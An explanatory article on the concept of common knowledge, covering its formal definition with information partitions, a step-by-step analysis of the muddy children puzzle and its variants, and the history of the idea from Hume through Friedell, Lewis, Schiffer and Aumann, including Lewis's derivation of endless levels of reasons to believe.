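# Common knowledge: origins, definitions and logic

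## What does common knowledge add when everyone already knows?

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers use the idea to explain conventions such as stopping at a red light. Economists use it to state what players in a game assume about each other, and computer scientists use it to work out what machines that exchange messages can do together.

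Common knowledge requires much more than everyone knowing a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) begins with a small case in which the extra requirement makes a difference. Students arrive for a class, each knowing that the instructor will be late and perhaps supposing that she alone knows. Then one of them says aloud, "Peter told me he will be late again." Nobody learns anything new about Peter, but each student now knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on.

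People sometimes speak for this reason. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a waiter spills gravy on a guest's white gown, she glares at him, and he says it was his fault. He could tell from her face that she already knew this, but he wanted her to know that he knew it too.

In everyday English, "common knowledge" means what any educated person knows, such as the capital of France. The technical term always refers to a particular group, and it requires that everyone in the group knows the fact, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Two strangers may both know the capital of Australia, but if each doubts that the other does, it is not common knowledge between them. Two friends who watch a vase fall while standing face to face have common knowledge that it fell, even if nobody else has heard about it. The weaker condition, that everyone knows the fact, is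 called mutual knowledge, though some older authors use that phrase for common knowledge itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis, the philosopher who introduced the technical term, later called it "unfortunate" because nothing in his account guarantees that what people share in this way is true, as the word "knowledge" implies.

### States, events and what an agent knows

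Sentences such as "she knows that he knows that she knows" soon become hard to follow, so logicians and economists work with sets instead. A state is a full description of one way things could be. An event is a set of states, and it holds when the actual state is in that set. For example, the event that it is raining in London is the set of all states in which it is raining there. Each agent has an information partition, which divides the states into cells. The agent cannot tell apart states in the same cell.

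*A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of the textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge* by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, describes a card game played with an ace, a king and a queen. Players 1 and 2 take one card each and the third stays face down, which gives six possible states. Suppose player 1 has the ace and player 2 the king. Player 1 sees only the ace, so his cell contains two states, ace–king and ace–queen. He knows the state is not king–queen, but the model must still include that state to represent what he knows about player 2's knowledge. He cannot rule out ace–queen, and in that state player 2, seeing her queen, could not rule out king–queen.

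With P_i(s) for the cell of agent i that contains state s, the definitions are these:

- Agent i knows A at the states where i's whole cell lies inside A: K_i A = {s : P_i(s) ⊆ A}.
- Everyone knows A at the states where each of the n agents knows it: E A = K_1 A ∩ K_2 A ∩ … ∩ K_n A.
- E^m A applies "everyone knows" m times: E^1 A = E A, and E^(m+1) A = E(E^m A).
- A is common knowledge at the states where E^m A holds for every finite m: C A = E^1 A ∩ E^2 A ∩ E^3 A ∩ …

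Since K_i A is itself an event, another agent can know it or fail to know it, and the order of the names matters. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Ann, who e-mails Bob about a dinner. Once Bob has read the message, he knows that Ann knows about the dinner. Ann does not know that Bob knows, because as far as she can tell, he may not have read it.

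There is a quick way to check any of these levels. Start at the actual state and step to any state that some agent cannot tell apart from it, then step again from there. E^m A holds exactly when A holds at every state that m such steps can reach. C A holds when A is true at everything within reach, however many steps it takes. (Other definitions of common knowledge avoid the infinite list altogether.)

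Modeling knowledge with partitions involves four assumptions about individual knowledge. The first is truth, K_i A ⊆ A, which means that nobody knows a falsehood. It holds because the actual state always lies in the agent's own cell. The second is closure under inference, K_i A ∩ K_i(A → B) ⊆ K_i B, where A → B is the event that A fails or B holds. It means that an agent who knows A, and knows that A implies B, also knows B. The third is positive introspection, K_i A ⊆ K_i K_i A, which means that agents who know something know that they know it. The fourth is negative introspection, ¬K_i A ⊆ K_i ¬K_i A, which means that agents who do not know something know that they do not. Both kinds of introspection hold because an agent has the same information at every state in a cell.

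These are idealisations, and some are stronger than others. Philosophers mostly accept that truth distinguishes knowledge from belief. Closure is a much stronger assumption, since it means that every agent knows all the logical consequences of what she knows. *A Model for Knowledge* defends closure only if "i knows A" means that A follows from i's information, whether or not i has worked it out. Negative introspection fails for anyone who has never thought of the question. Some economists hoped to model such unawareness by dropping negative introspection, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 1998 result showed that standard models of this kind are unsuitable for this purpose.

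### Three children, eight states

The standard test case is a puzzle about muddy children. Anne, Bill and Cath have been playing outside, and some may have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other two foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." He then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if their own forehead is muddy, and each time they all answer at once. It is common knowledge among them that the father tells the truth, that everyone can see and hear, and that all three children are honest and reason perfectly.

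Three digits represent a state, one each for Anne, Bill and Cath in that order, with 1 for muddy and 0 for clean. In 110, for example, Anne and Bill are muddy and Cath is clean. Before the father speaks, each child's cell contains two states that differ only in that child's own digit.

| Actual state | Anne cannot rule out | Bill cannot rule out | Cath cannot rule out | Question at which the muddy children answer "Yes" |
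|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000, 100 | 000, 010 | 000, 001 | none (the father's sentence would be false) |
| 100 | 000, 100 | 100, 110 | 100, 101 | first |
| 010 | 010, 110 | 000, 010 | 010, 011 | first |
| 001 | 001, 101 | 001, 011 | 000, 001 | first |
| 110 | 010, 110 | 100, 110 | 110, 111 | second |
| 101 | 001, 101 | 101, 111 | 100, 101 | second |
| 011 | 011, 111 | 001, 011 | 010, 011 | second |
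| 111 | 011, 111 | 101, 111 | 110, 111 | third |

If the actual state is 110, Anne sees mud on Bill and none on Cath, so she considers 010 and 110 possible. Bill considers 100 and 110 possible, and Cath, who sees two muddy faces, considers 110 and 111 possible. All three therefore know that somebody is muddy. This event, p, that somebody is muddy contains every state except 000.

The father's announcement removes only 000. At 110 this changes no child's cell. Anne's still contains 010 and 110, and the other two children's cells are also unchanged. The only cells that shrink are those that contained 000. At 010, for example, Bill could not exclude 000 before the announcement, but now he can. He would see two clean faces and answer "Yes" to the first question. At 110 Anne cannot rule out 010, so she now has a reason to watch for Bill's answer.

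All three children answer "No" to the first question. This rules out 100, 010 and 001, the states with only one muddy child, because that child would have answered "Yes". Four states remain: 110, 101, 011 and 111. Anne had considered only 010 and 110 possible, so with 010 ruled out she knows that she is muddy. Bill reasons the same way from 100 and 110. At the second question both answer "Yes", while Cath still considers 110 and 111 possible. In 111 nobody could have known yet, so their answers rule it out, and at the third question Cath can say that she knows she is clean.

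If all three had also answered "No" to the second question, that would have removed 110, 101 and 011, leaving only 111, and all three would have answered "Yes" to the third. *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (van Ditmarsch, 2026) points out that clean children also eventually answer "Yes" if the father asks who knows *whether* they are muddy, but only the muddy ones do if he asks who knows *that* they are muddy.

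Without the announcement, the children never work out whether they are muddy. In each of the eight states, every child considers two states possible, one in which they are muddy and one in which they are clean, so they all answer "No". Everyone could have predicted these answers, so hearing them rules out no states. The children therefore know no more when the father asks again, and they answer "No" however many times he repeats the question.

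### The level that was missing

The same argument works for any number of children. If exactly k are muddy, everyone answers "No" to the first k − 1 questions and the muddy children answer "Yes" to the kth. For k = 1, the muddy child sees only clean faces, so she learns from the announcement that she is muddy. Now suppose the claim holds for k, and let k + 1 children be muddy. A muddy child sees k muddy faces, so either there are k muddy children and she is clean, or there are k + 1 and she is one of them. In both cases everyone answers "No" to the first k − 1 questions, but in the first case the k muddy children would answer "Yes" to question k. When nobody does, she knows that she is muddy, and she answers "Yes" to question k + 1. Every other muddy child reasons in the same way. A clean child sees k + 1 muddy faces, so she cannot yet tell whether she is muddy.

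*Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) tells the story with a hundred muddy children, who sit through ninety-nine requests and all stand up at the hundredth. Each child could see ninety-nine muddy foreheads from the start. They lacked a particular level of knowledge about one another, and the steps between states show which level.

With two muddy children, at 110, everyone knows p, so E p holds. But Anne cannot rule out 010, and in 010 Bill could not rule out 000, where p is false. Anne therefore does not know that Bill knows that somebody is muddy. The missing level is E^2 p. With three muddy children, at 111, two steps never lead to 000, so E^2 p holds already. Three steps do lead there: Anne's takes the path to 011, Bill's to 001 and Cath's to 000. Anne does not know that Bill knows that Cath knows that somebody is muddy, and the missing level is E^3 p. (With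 one muddy child even E p is missing, and for that child the announcement is plain news.)

Each step changes only one forehead, so it takes k steps to get from k muddy children to none. Before the father speaks, therefore, E^(k−1) p holds and E^k p does not. Halpern and Moses (1990) draw this general conclusion in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, and add that E^k p is enough for the muddy children to work out that they are muddy. The announcement gives them C p, which includes every level, but Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) state explicitly in *Common knowledge revisited* that the children do not need that much. The puzzle shows that one more level can matter, and that which level matters depends on the case, but it does not show that anyone ever needs the whole infinite list. Supplying every level has the practical advantage of working for any number of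 muddy children. Halpern and Moses also discuss a problem about two generals for which, they argue, no finite level is enough.

How the children receive the fact also matters. Halpern and Moses observe that when two or more children are muddy, the father would not help by telling each child the same thing without the others noticing. Each child would hear what they already knew and learn nothing about the others.

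In a variant that van Ditmarsch adapts from earlier work by Moses, Danny Dolev and Halpern, the father promises each child a letter containing the information. The children trust him to deliver the letters but do not know when the others will get theirs. Suppose that Anne and Bill are muddy and that all the letters arrive before the first question. Nobody steps forward at that question. At the second, Anne does not know whether Bill had read his letter before the first. If he had not, he would have stood still even if she were clean, so she cannot conclude that she is muddy. Bill is in the same position, and neither of them ever steps forward.

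More information can also leave the children worse off. *A Model for Knowledge* sets an exercise in which the father says "Anne is muddy." This implies p and makes it common knowledge, but it removes four states instead of one, leaving 100, 110, 101 and 111. In all four, Anne answers "Yes" and the other two answer "No", so the answers carry no information and Bill and Cath never find out whether they are muddy. The claim that E^k p is enough therefore depends on the father having said no more than p.

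The father's original sentence excludes one of the possible states, and because the states are arranged symmetrically, excluding any other would work as well. With three children there are eight states, and according to van Ditmarsch (2025), everyone eventually learns whether they are muddy whichever one the father excludes. For instance, he could exclude the state in which all three are muddy by saying, "Not all of you are muddy."

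### Laughing ladies, lost steps and a bucket of water

The muddy children puzzle is older than the theory of common knowledge. Van Ditmarsch's history of the puzzle goes back to a footnote in an 1823 edition of Rabelais, which describes a parlour game. Two players secretly blacken their fingers with burnt cork and then pinch their neighbours' faces, and each smeared victim thinks that the company is laughing at the other one. Van Ditmarsch concedes that it is generous to call this a logic puzzle. In Japan the puzzle is known as "Dirac's Riddle", apparently because the physicist Paul Dirac told it there, perhaps in 1929. The earliest direct twentieth-century source that van Ditmarsch has found is a 1942 puzzle book by Maurice Kraitchik, in which a joker paints the faces of three sleeping philosophers.

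The mathematician J. E. Littlewood moved the scene to a railway carriage in *A Mathematician's Miscellany* (1953). Three ladies, A, B and C, all have dirty faces and are all laughing, when A suddenly thinks, "Heavens! I must be laughable." If A's face were clean, B would conclude that C was laughing at B, and would stop laughing. Since B goes on laughing, A's face must be dirty. The laughter, which everyone can see and hear, takes the place of the father's announcement. Van Ditmarsch remarks that the story has a gap, because B and C are just as clever as A and nothing settles which of them should stop laughing first. The carriage has no equivalent of the father's repeated question, which creates a series of rounds in which everyone acts at once and sees what the others did.

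In 1958, George Gamow and Marvin Stern told of forty unfaithful wives whose husbands each know about every unfaithful wife except their own. This was the first version in which only some of the group have the condition they must discover. Later versions used coloured hats, spots on the foreheads of wise men or barbecue sauce. The version with mud comes from the logician Jon Barwise, who published it in 1981, and Halpern and Moses adopted it.

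Other variants test how much the argument depends on its assumptions. Suppose that only Anne is muddy, but she makes a mistake in her reasoning and doesn't step forward at the first question. Bill and Cath each see one muddy face, wrongly conclude that they must be muddy too, and step forward at the next question. A person's failure to step forward is evidence only if the others can rely on that person to step forward when they should.

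In another variant, Anne and Bill are muddy, and after the announcement the father empties a bucket of water over Anne. She steps forward at the first question because she now knows that she is clean. Bill could otherwise have worked out from her response whether he was muddy. But now she would step forward either way, so he never finds out.

Real people often make slips of this kind. Experimenters call the puzzle the dirty faces game. Weber (2001) saw that it can be used to measure how many steps of reasoning people manage, since the number they need depends on how many players have dirty faces. His groups did not behave as the theory predicts, although individuals came closer. Lin (2022), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, reports that around half of the subjects in Weber's experiment and in one that Ralph Bayer and Mickey Chan published in 2007 could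 not manage even two steps.

Distrust might be part of the trouble, because a careful player has good reason to doubt that a stranger's silence means anything. In *Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory*, Bayer and Renou (2016) used a computerised version designed to separate reasoning ability from beliefs about the other players. Their subjects managed two to three steps of reasoning on average. That is more than earlier studies suggested, and enough for a typical subject to solve the puzzle with two muddy faces and perhaps three.

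## Who formulated the idea, and for what purpose?

Versions of the muddy children puzzle circulated for years before anyone defined common knowledge, which is what the children gain from the father's announcement. Most of those who defined it were studying other problems, such as how conventions arise, what it takes to mean something by an utterance, or how to play against an opponent whose information is uncertain.

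### Farmers, spouses and rival firms

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume wanted to explain how people could come to respect each other's property without a government to enforce it. He thought promising was itself a convention, so a promise could not be the explanation. He argued that each person leaves other people's goods alone because she expects them to leave hers alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Hume as holding that conventions would disappear if people did not know what behaviour to expect from one another. Hume wrote that the parties' sense of a common interest must be "known to both", which is mutual knowledge, the first level of the hierarchy. He did not ask whether each party must also know that the other knows.

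Hume did describe one case of a person reasoning about another's reasoning. Two farmers have corn that ripens at different times, and each needs the other's help to bring in the full harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later works out that her neighbour, once she has helped him, will gain nothing by helping her. She therefore doesn't help him, he doesn't help her, and both lose part of their crop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* describes this as perhaps the earliest argument by backward induction, which starts from the last move in a game and reasons towards the first. It also points out that she must know that he is rational and understands the situation, but he need not know the same about her.

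J. E. Littlewood told the story of the laughing ladies in 1953 to entertain. He presented it as genuine mathematical reasoning made from very little material, and extended the argument by induction to any number of ladies. He did not claim to have invented the story, and he had no name for the knowledge the ladies share.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about bargaining and nuclear deterrence, asked how people coordinate when they cannot talk. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he imagined a man who loses his wife in a department store, with no agreed place to meet. The husband cannot simply predict where she will go, because she will go wherever she expects him to go, and that depends on where she thinks he expects her to go. Schelling saw that this regress has no end. The couple escape it by thinking of a meeting place so obvious that each is sure it is obvious to both. Schelling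 had therefore described the endless levels of expectation and the kind of conspicuous fact that makes it unnecessary to reason through them, but he did not define a state in which all the levels hold. Schelling (1980) recalled in a later preface that he had wanted an elementary theory, useful to people with practical problems, and that most game theorists had stayed "at the mathematical frontier".

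John Harsanyi encountered the regress while studying games whose players lack information about one another. A firm that does not know its rival's costs has to estimate them, along with what the rival believes about the firm's costs, what the rival believes about the firm's estimates, and so on. In a paper published in three parts in 1967 and 1968, Harsanyi replaced this series of estimates with "types". A player's type fixes her payoffs and her beliefs about the other players' types, and a single probability distribution covers every combination of types.

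Suppose two firms each have low or high costs. The probability is 0.4 that both have low costs, 0.4 that both have high costs, and 0.1 for each of the two mixed cases. A firm with low costs gives probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 to its rival having low costs too. A rival with low costs would also give probability 0.8 to the first firm having low costs, while a rival with high costs would give it only 0.2. The first firm is therefore 80% confident that the rival's estimate is 0.8, and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is 0.2. Every higher level of beliefs about beliefs can be calculated from the same four probabilities, but only if both firms use them, each takes it for granted that the other does, and so on. Harsanyi had in effect assumed that the distribution was common knowledge, without defining common knowledge.

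According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Nozick, later famous for his political philosophy, described common knowledge in his 1963 doctoral dissertation but did not develop the idea.

### Friedell's "common opinion"

The sociologist Morris Friedell was the first to treat common knowledge mathematically. He wrote a technical report on the subject in 1967 and published an article, *On the structure of shared awareness*, in the journal *Behavioral Science* in January 1969. Friedell (1969) wanted to model sentences of the form "A thinks B thinks …". The abstract says such sentences come up in game-like situations and in the sociology of knowledge, which studies how social life shapes what people believe.

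Friedell's tool was a Boolean algebra with operators. A Boolean algebra is a collection of propositions that one can combine with "and", "or" and "not". Events are one example. An operator turns one proposition into another. Friedell wrote Ax for the proposition that A believes x, so ABx means that A believes that B believes x. He then defined an operator for complete consensus, or "common opinion". With A_1, A_2, … for the members of the group, it comes to this:

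common opinion that x = ⋂_{j ≥ 1} (⋂_i A_i)^j x

The inner intersection is the proposition that everyone believes x. The exponent j applies "everyone believes" j times, just as E^m applies "everyone knows" m times, and the outer intersection collects all the levels. In a group of two, the first level is Ax and Bx, and the second is AAx, ABx, BAx and BBx. Level j has 2^j such sentences.

According to the abstract, Friedell also derived the properties of his operators from postulates. Such a derivation could start from the standard assumption that a person believes "x and y" exactly when she believes x and believes y. If x implies y, then x is the same proposition as "x and y", so anyone who believes x also believes y. Therefore, if everyone believes x, everyone believes y, and the same reasoning applies at every level of beliefs about others' beliefs. So if x is a group's common opinion, everything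 that x implies is also its common opinion.

Friedell defined common belief rather than common knowledge, because his operators express belief, which can be false. Everyone in a group can believe something false, believe that everyone believes it, and so on through every level. Common knowledge must be true, so defining it with the same formula requires adding the postulate that Ax implies x.

Friedell nevertheless used the words "common knowledge" for one of his examples, eye contact. He started from the principle that anyone who sees another person looking at them is also seen looking back. He wrote that this principle, together with some simpler ones, is enough to prove that eye contact produces "common knowledge of the presence of the interactants". The passage appears in *Common Knowledge and Common Belief* (van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and Verbrugge, 2009), a dialogue between imaginary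 scholars from several fields.

One way to fill in the argument is to let x be the event that two people are looking each other in the eye. Both notice whenever this happens, so x implies that everyone believes x. By the rule about implication, "everyone believes x" then implies "everyone believes that everyone believes x", and each further level follows from the one before. Friedell added that the great emotional and social importance of eye contact is no coincidence. Nagel (2024), in *Common knowledge and its limits*, argues that eye contact and similar two-way signals unite people in a shared state of mind, and bases an alternative definition of common knowledge on this.

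Friedell's article also has a sociological discussion of what people are jointly aware of, how stable that awareness is and how it changes. One of his cases is the open secret, where something is common knowledge but everyone involved pretends the opposite is true. The pretence deceives nobody, and the secret remains common knowledge. A character in the dialogue by van Ditmarsch and colleagues remarks that many later writers on common knowledge have unknowingly been expanding on Friedell's examples.

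Friedell ended by applying his model to a class of two-person zero-sum games, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. The usual theory requires the players to know certain things about each other. Friedell relaxed these requirements and solved the resulting games. An invented example shows how much the requirements can matter. A woman hides a coin in one of her fists, and a man wins it if he guesses which one. He can watch her hands in a mirror behind her.

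- If she does not know about the mirror, he always wins.
- If she knows about it and he doesn't realise this, she can pretend to put the coin in one hand, slip it into the other, and always win.
- If he does realise it, and she doesn't suspect that he does, he chooses the opposite hand and wins again.

Each further level of knowledge about the mirror changes who wins, although the coin and the rules stay the same. If the mirror is common knowledge, the player who looks in it can no longer rely on what he sees, and both players do best to choose at random.

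### Conventions without an agreement

David Lewis came to the subject through language. Philosophers often say that words have their meanings by convention. But if a convention is an agreement, people would already have needed a language to make the first one. Lewis wanted to show that conventions can arise without anybody agreeing to them in words. In a letter of February 1965, quoted in Janssen-Lauret and MacBride's *An Intellectual Biography of the Young David Lewis*, he asked the philosopher W. V. Quine to supervise a thesis on "tacit conventions of language".

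Lewis became interested in game theory through a part-time position at the Hudson Institute, a think-tank then best known for its work on nuclear deterrence and civil defence. In *Convention* (1969) he treated conventions as regularities that solve coordination problems of the kind Schelling studied. Drivers keep to one side of the road because they expect other drivers to do so, and the other drivers have expectations about them too. Lewis needed common knowledge to explain how these expectations support each other, and he based it on a public state of affairs that gives everyone reason to believe the fact in question. *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (2025) points out that, despite its name, his notion produces reasons to believe at the higher levels, not knowledge. So neither Friedell nor Lewis, the two writers with the best claim to have founded the subject, defined common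 knowledge in the strict sense.

### Meaning with nothing hidden

Stephen Schiffer wanted to explain what it takes for a speaker to mean something. In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice had proposed that a speaker means something when she intends to produce an effect in her audience, such as a belief, and intends this to happen partly because the audience recognizes her intention. P. F. Strawson replied in 1964 with a counterexample. Suppose that S wants A to believe something and plants evidence for it. S knows that A is watching, but A does not know that S knows this. A can see that the evidence is not genuine, and S is counting on A to think, "S wants me to believe this, so it is probably true." Grice's conditions hold, but S has not communicated with A, because S keeps part of the plan secret.

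We can rule out this case by requiring that S also intend A to recognise the hidden intention, but a critic can then describe a more elaborate case, with the secret one level higher. In *Meaning* (1972) Schiffer tried to end the series with what he called mutual knowledge*, where the asterisk marks a technical term. S and A mutually know* that p when S knows p, A knows p, S knows that A knows p, A knows that S knows p, S knows that A knows that S knows p, and so on. On his account, a speaker must intend that she and her audience will mutually know* what she is trying to do, which leaves no level at which she could hide an intention.

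Schiffer's list alternates between the two people. The definition of common knowledge through E^m also includes items such as "S knows that S knows p". In models with information partitions, these extra items make no difference, because an agent who knows something always knows that she knows it. Schiffer's mutual knowledge* is then common knowledge in a group of two. Unlike Lewis, Schiffer made the endless list the definition, and the 2006 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this definition as the standard analysis in philosophy and social science.

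### Economists and computer scientists

In 1976 Robert Aumann needed the idea to ask whether two people who start from the same probabilities can knowingly disagree. He used information partitions to define exactly when their opinions are common knowledge. A year later the philosopher Gilbert Harman proposed a self-referential definition of common knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schiffer, Aumann and Harman worked independently.

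In computer science, the idea first came up in research on common-sense reasoning. In the early 1970s John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote a short note formalising the wise men puzzle (a form of the muddy children puzzle) and a riddle about the sum and product of two numbers. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues mention that he did not think the note important enough to publish. In it he combined the agents' separate "cannot tell apart" relations into a single relation that links all states connected by a chain of steps. This relation is needed to check whether a fact is common knowledge. *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of *Reasoning about Knowledge*, repeats McCarthy's less technical description of common knowledge as what "any fool" knows.

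Designers of distributed systems, in which separate machines cooperate by exchanging messages, often reason informally about what one machine "knows" about another. The computer scientists Halpern and Moses wrote a paper, first presented in 1984, to make this reasoning precise and to find out what the machines can achieve together. Philosophers and economists already had several definitions of common knowledge by then. The paper added a detailed account of how communication produces common knowledge or fails to.

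### Who was first?

In the dialogue by van Ditmarsch and colleagues, the computer scientist says that if anyone is "the father of common knowledge", it is Friedell. He has a good claim. Nozick described the notion earlier but did nothing further with it. Friedell's report dates from 1967 and his article from January 1969, the year Lewis's book *Convention* appeared.

However, these dates exaggerate his lead. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride show that Lewis had written a paper called "Meaning and Convention" by February 1965, and that he had finished his thesis when he took up a post in Los Angeles in 1966. Publishers were looking at the thesis in March 1967, and one accepted it in May. Lewis then revised it substantially, so it is uncertain when he wrote the passage on common knowledge. But the two men were probably working on the idea at about the same time, and neither is likely to have taken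 it from the other.

Friedell was more rigorous mathematically, since his definition is a formula from which one can derive theorems. Lewis argued in prose, and several later authors have formalised his argument using different tools. But Lewis explained how people come to have endless levels of belief and why a convention depends on them. He did this for conventions in general, whereas Friedell's argument about eye contact covers a special case. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly credits Friedell with the first mathematical analysis and application, and Lewis with the first "full-fledged philosophical analysis".

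Earlier versions of the encyclopedia, from 2006 and 2008, state that Lewis was the first to give an explicit analysis, and do not mention Friedell in their history of the idea. By 2013 the notes included thanks to Scott Boorman, Johan van Benthem and Brian Skyrms for drawing attention to Friedell's work. The scholars in the 2009 dialogue hear of him through the game theorist Dov Samet, who handed out a copy of Friedell's article at a workshop in Amsterdam. They observe that economists commonly believed Aumann was first, that philosophers commonly believed Lewis was, and that both groups were wrong.

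Friedell's article was probably neglected for ordinary reasons, and nobody seems to have suppressed or rejected it. He was a sociologist writing in a journal of behavioural science, while the later work was mostly in philosophy, economics and computer science. He used "shared awareness" in his title and called his operator "common opinion", so a reader looking for "common knowledge" could easily miss both. Lewis and Aumann also gave their colleagues something they could use at once, Lewis a theory of convention and Aumann a surprising theorem.

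Friedell's contribution is still easy to overlook. Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, cites him for his examples of social practices. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023), an economics paper, credits Lewis with coining and defining the term and Aumann with bringing it into economics. It is doubtful that Lewis coined the term, since Friedell had already used it in his passage on eye contact in January 1969.

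## How did Lewis derive endless levels of belief from one public fact?

In about six pages of *Convention*, Lewis worked out how one public event, such as two people agreeing aloud to meet again, can give them endless levels of reasons to believe.

Suppose that Dora and Max are talking on a park bench and have to break off. Each says, "I'll be here at noon tomorrow," and each hears the other. Let A be this state of affairs, and let F be the fact in question, that both of them will come. By Lewis's definition, which Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, quotes in full, F is common knowledge between Dora and Max if A holds and meets three conditions:

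1. Dora and Max both have reason to believe that A holds.
2. A indicates to both of them that both have reason to believe that A holds.
3. A indicates to both of them that F.

Lewis called any such state of affairs a "basis for common knowledge". The definition does not list the endless levels of reasons to believe. He argued separately that a basis produces them, a result that Vromen calls Lewis's theorem.

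### Reasons and indications

A person has reason to believe whatever her evidence and standards of inference support, whether or not she draws the conclusion. Anyone who can add has reason to believe that 4,817 + 2,396 = 7,213. She has reason to believe infinitely many other sums too, though she will only ever work out a few. Similarly, Dora can have endless levels of reasons to believe things about Max without thinking endless thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these reasons as potential beliefs, which make the infinite hierarchy harmless.

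Someone can also have reason to believe something and still be wrong. Dora has reason to believe that Max will come, although he might fall ill. *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* uses this difference from knowledge to argue that reasons to believe can continue through every level in cases where knowledge cannot.

Lewis's other basic term is "indicates". A indicates F to Dora if, supposing she had reason to believe that A held, she "would thereby have reason to believe" F. The word "thereby" requires her reason to believe F to come from her reason to believe A. Dora already has reason to believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia, so in the logician's thin sense of "if", she has reason to believe this if she has reason to believe A. But the conversation on the bench does not indicate it to her, because her reason comes from somewhere else. If "indicates" meant only this thin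 "if", A would indicate to Dora everything she already had reason to believe.

What a state of affairs indicates to someone depends on her inductive standards (how she draws conclusions from evidence) and her background information. If people in Max's home town make appointments only to be polite, Dora's words might not indicate to him that she will come.

### The first three levels

The derivation uses two rules. Lewis called the first "detachment": if A indicates something to a person, and she has reason to believe that A holds, then she has reason to believe that thing. This rule follows directly from the meaning of "indicates".

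The second rule lets one person attribute her own inference to another. Suppose A indicates X to Dora, and indicates to her that Max has reason to believe that A holds. Suppose also that she has reason to believe that Max shares her inductive standards and background information. Then A indicates to her that Max has reason to believe X.

With R_D for "Dora has reason to believe that" and R_M for the same about Max, the first three levels are as follows:

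- **First level.** A indicates F to Dora, by condition 3. She has reason to believe that A holds, by condition 1. Detachment gives R_D F. The same argument for Max gives R_M F.
- **Second level.** A indicates to Dora that Max has reason to believe that A holds, by condition 2. It also indicates F to her, and she has reason to believe that Max draws the same conclusions from A as she does. By the second rule, A indicates R_M F to her, and detachment gives R_D R_M F.
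- **Third level.** The conditions cover what A indicates to Dora about herself as well as about Max, so A also indicates R_D F to her. Since she has reason to believe that Max draws the same conclusions, A indicates R_M R_D F to her. Detachment gives R_D R_M R_D F.

So Dora has reason to believe that Max has reason to believe that she has reason to believe that they will both come. To reach the next level, we take what A indicated to her at the previous level, apply the second rule to it, and detach again. Every round uses conditions 1 and 2, but we need condition 3 only to start the process.

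The three conditions do not mention shared standards, but Lewis said the argument also needed "suitable ancillary premises regarding our rationality, inductive standards, and background information". Dora and Max must each have reason to believe that they reason alike, and the mere fact that they do is not enough. If Dora had no idea how Max reasons, she could still have reason to believe F, but this argument would not take her past the first level.

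This premise is stronger than it looks. At the third level, Dora relies on A indicating to Max that she has reason to believe F, which it does only if he has reason to believe that she shares his standards. The background information they share must therefore include the information that they share it, and each higher level needs a further layer of such information. Lewis derived the endless levels for a particular fact, such as tomorrow's meeting, from a general assumption that people reason alike and have reason to think so. The derivation is still useful because the same assumption can serve for any number of public facts.

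People can have good grounds for assuming that even strangers have had experiences similar to their own. In *Convention*, Lewis gives the example of a driver in the United States who has often seen cars on the right and almost never on the left. She has no reason to think her sample is unusual, so she can infer that the man driving towards her has also mostly seen people drive on the right, even if they have never seen any of the same cars. She can expect him to believe what she believes, to expect her to believe it, and so on. The two drivers have seen different parts of the same pattern rather than witnessed an event together.

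### From reasons to beliefs

People act on what they actually believe. If Dora has reason to expect Max but it never occurs to her that he will come, she may stay at home. Lewis held that a person who has reason to believe something will come to believe it if she is rational enough.

Higher levels of belief have more conditions. Dora will believe F if she is rational enough to draw the conclusion. To believe that Max believes F, she also needs reason to think that he is rational enough to draw it. To believe that he believes that she believes F, she needs reason to think that he has grounds for relying on her rationality. Lewis expected actual beliefs to stop after the first few levels, while the reasons for higher-level beliefs continue. He described the endless series as "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning".

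The reasons can also be misleading. Suppose a flood closes the park overnight and neither Dora nor Max can get to the bench. A still held, and both had reason to believe F at every level, but F was false. Lewis came to regret the name "common knowledge" because of cases like this. In a 1978 footnote he called the notion "overt belief", and some later writers prefer "common reason to believe", which fits his definition better.

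### Making the argument valid

Lewis's argument has a gap at the second rule, which takes Dora from her own inference to Max's. He stated the rule and gave a plausible explanation of it, but did not derive it from his definition of "indicates". Vromen concludes that, as Lewis left the argument, the rule has to count as an extra axiom.

Peter Vanderschraaf's 1998 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, uses sets of states. It replaces reasons to believe with knowledge, and "A indicates F to i" with K_i A ⊆ K_i F, which means that i knows F at every state where i knows A. It then builds the second rule into the definition of symmetric reasoners. People are symmetric reasoners with respect to A if, whenever one of them can infer from A that F holds and that another person knows A, she can also infer that the other person knows F.

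The theorem is then easy to prove. Dora knows A, so she knows F. Because she and Max are symmetric reasoners, she also knows that Max knows F, and repeating the argument gives every level of C F. The proof needs neither positive nor negative introspection, so it applies to people who sometimes know something without knowing that they know it.

Vanderschraaf's version connects Lewis's definition to the usual one, because a Lewisian basis that people know about is enough for common knowledge in the strict sense. But it does so by removing the distinction between having reason to believe something and believing it, so Dora now has to know infinitely many things, which Lewis had tried to avoid. The version also drops the word "thereby". In these models everyone knows any event that holds in every state, so every A "indicates" every such event, even an unrelated one.

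### A logic that each person endorses

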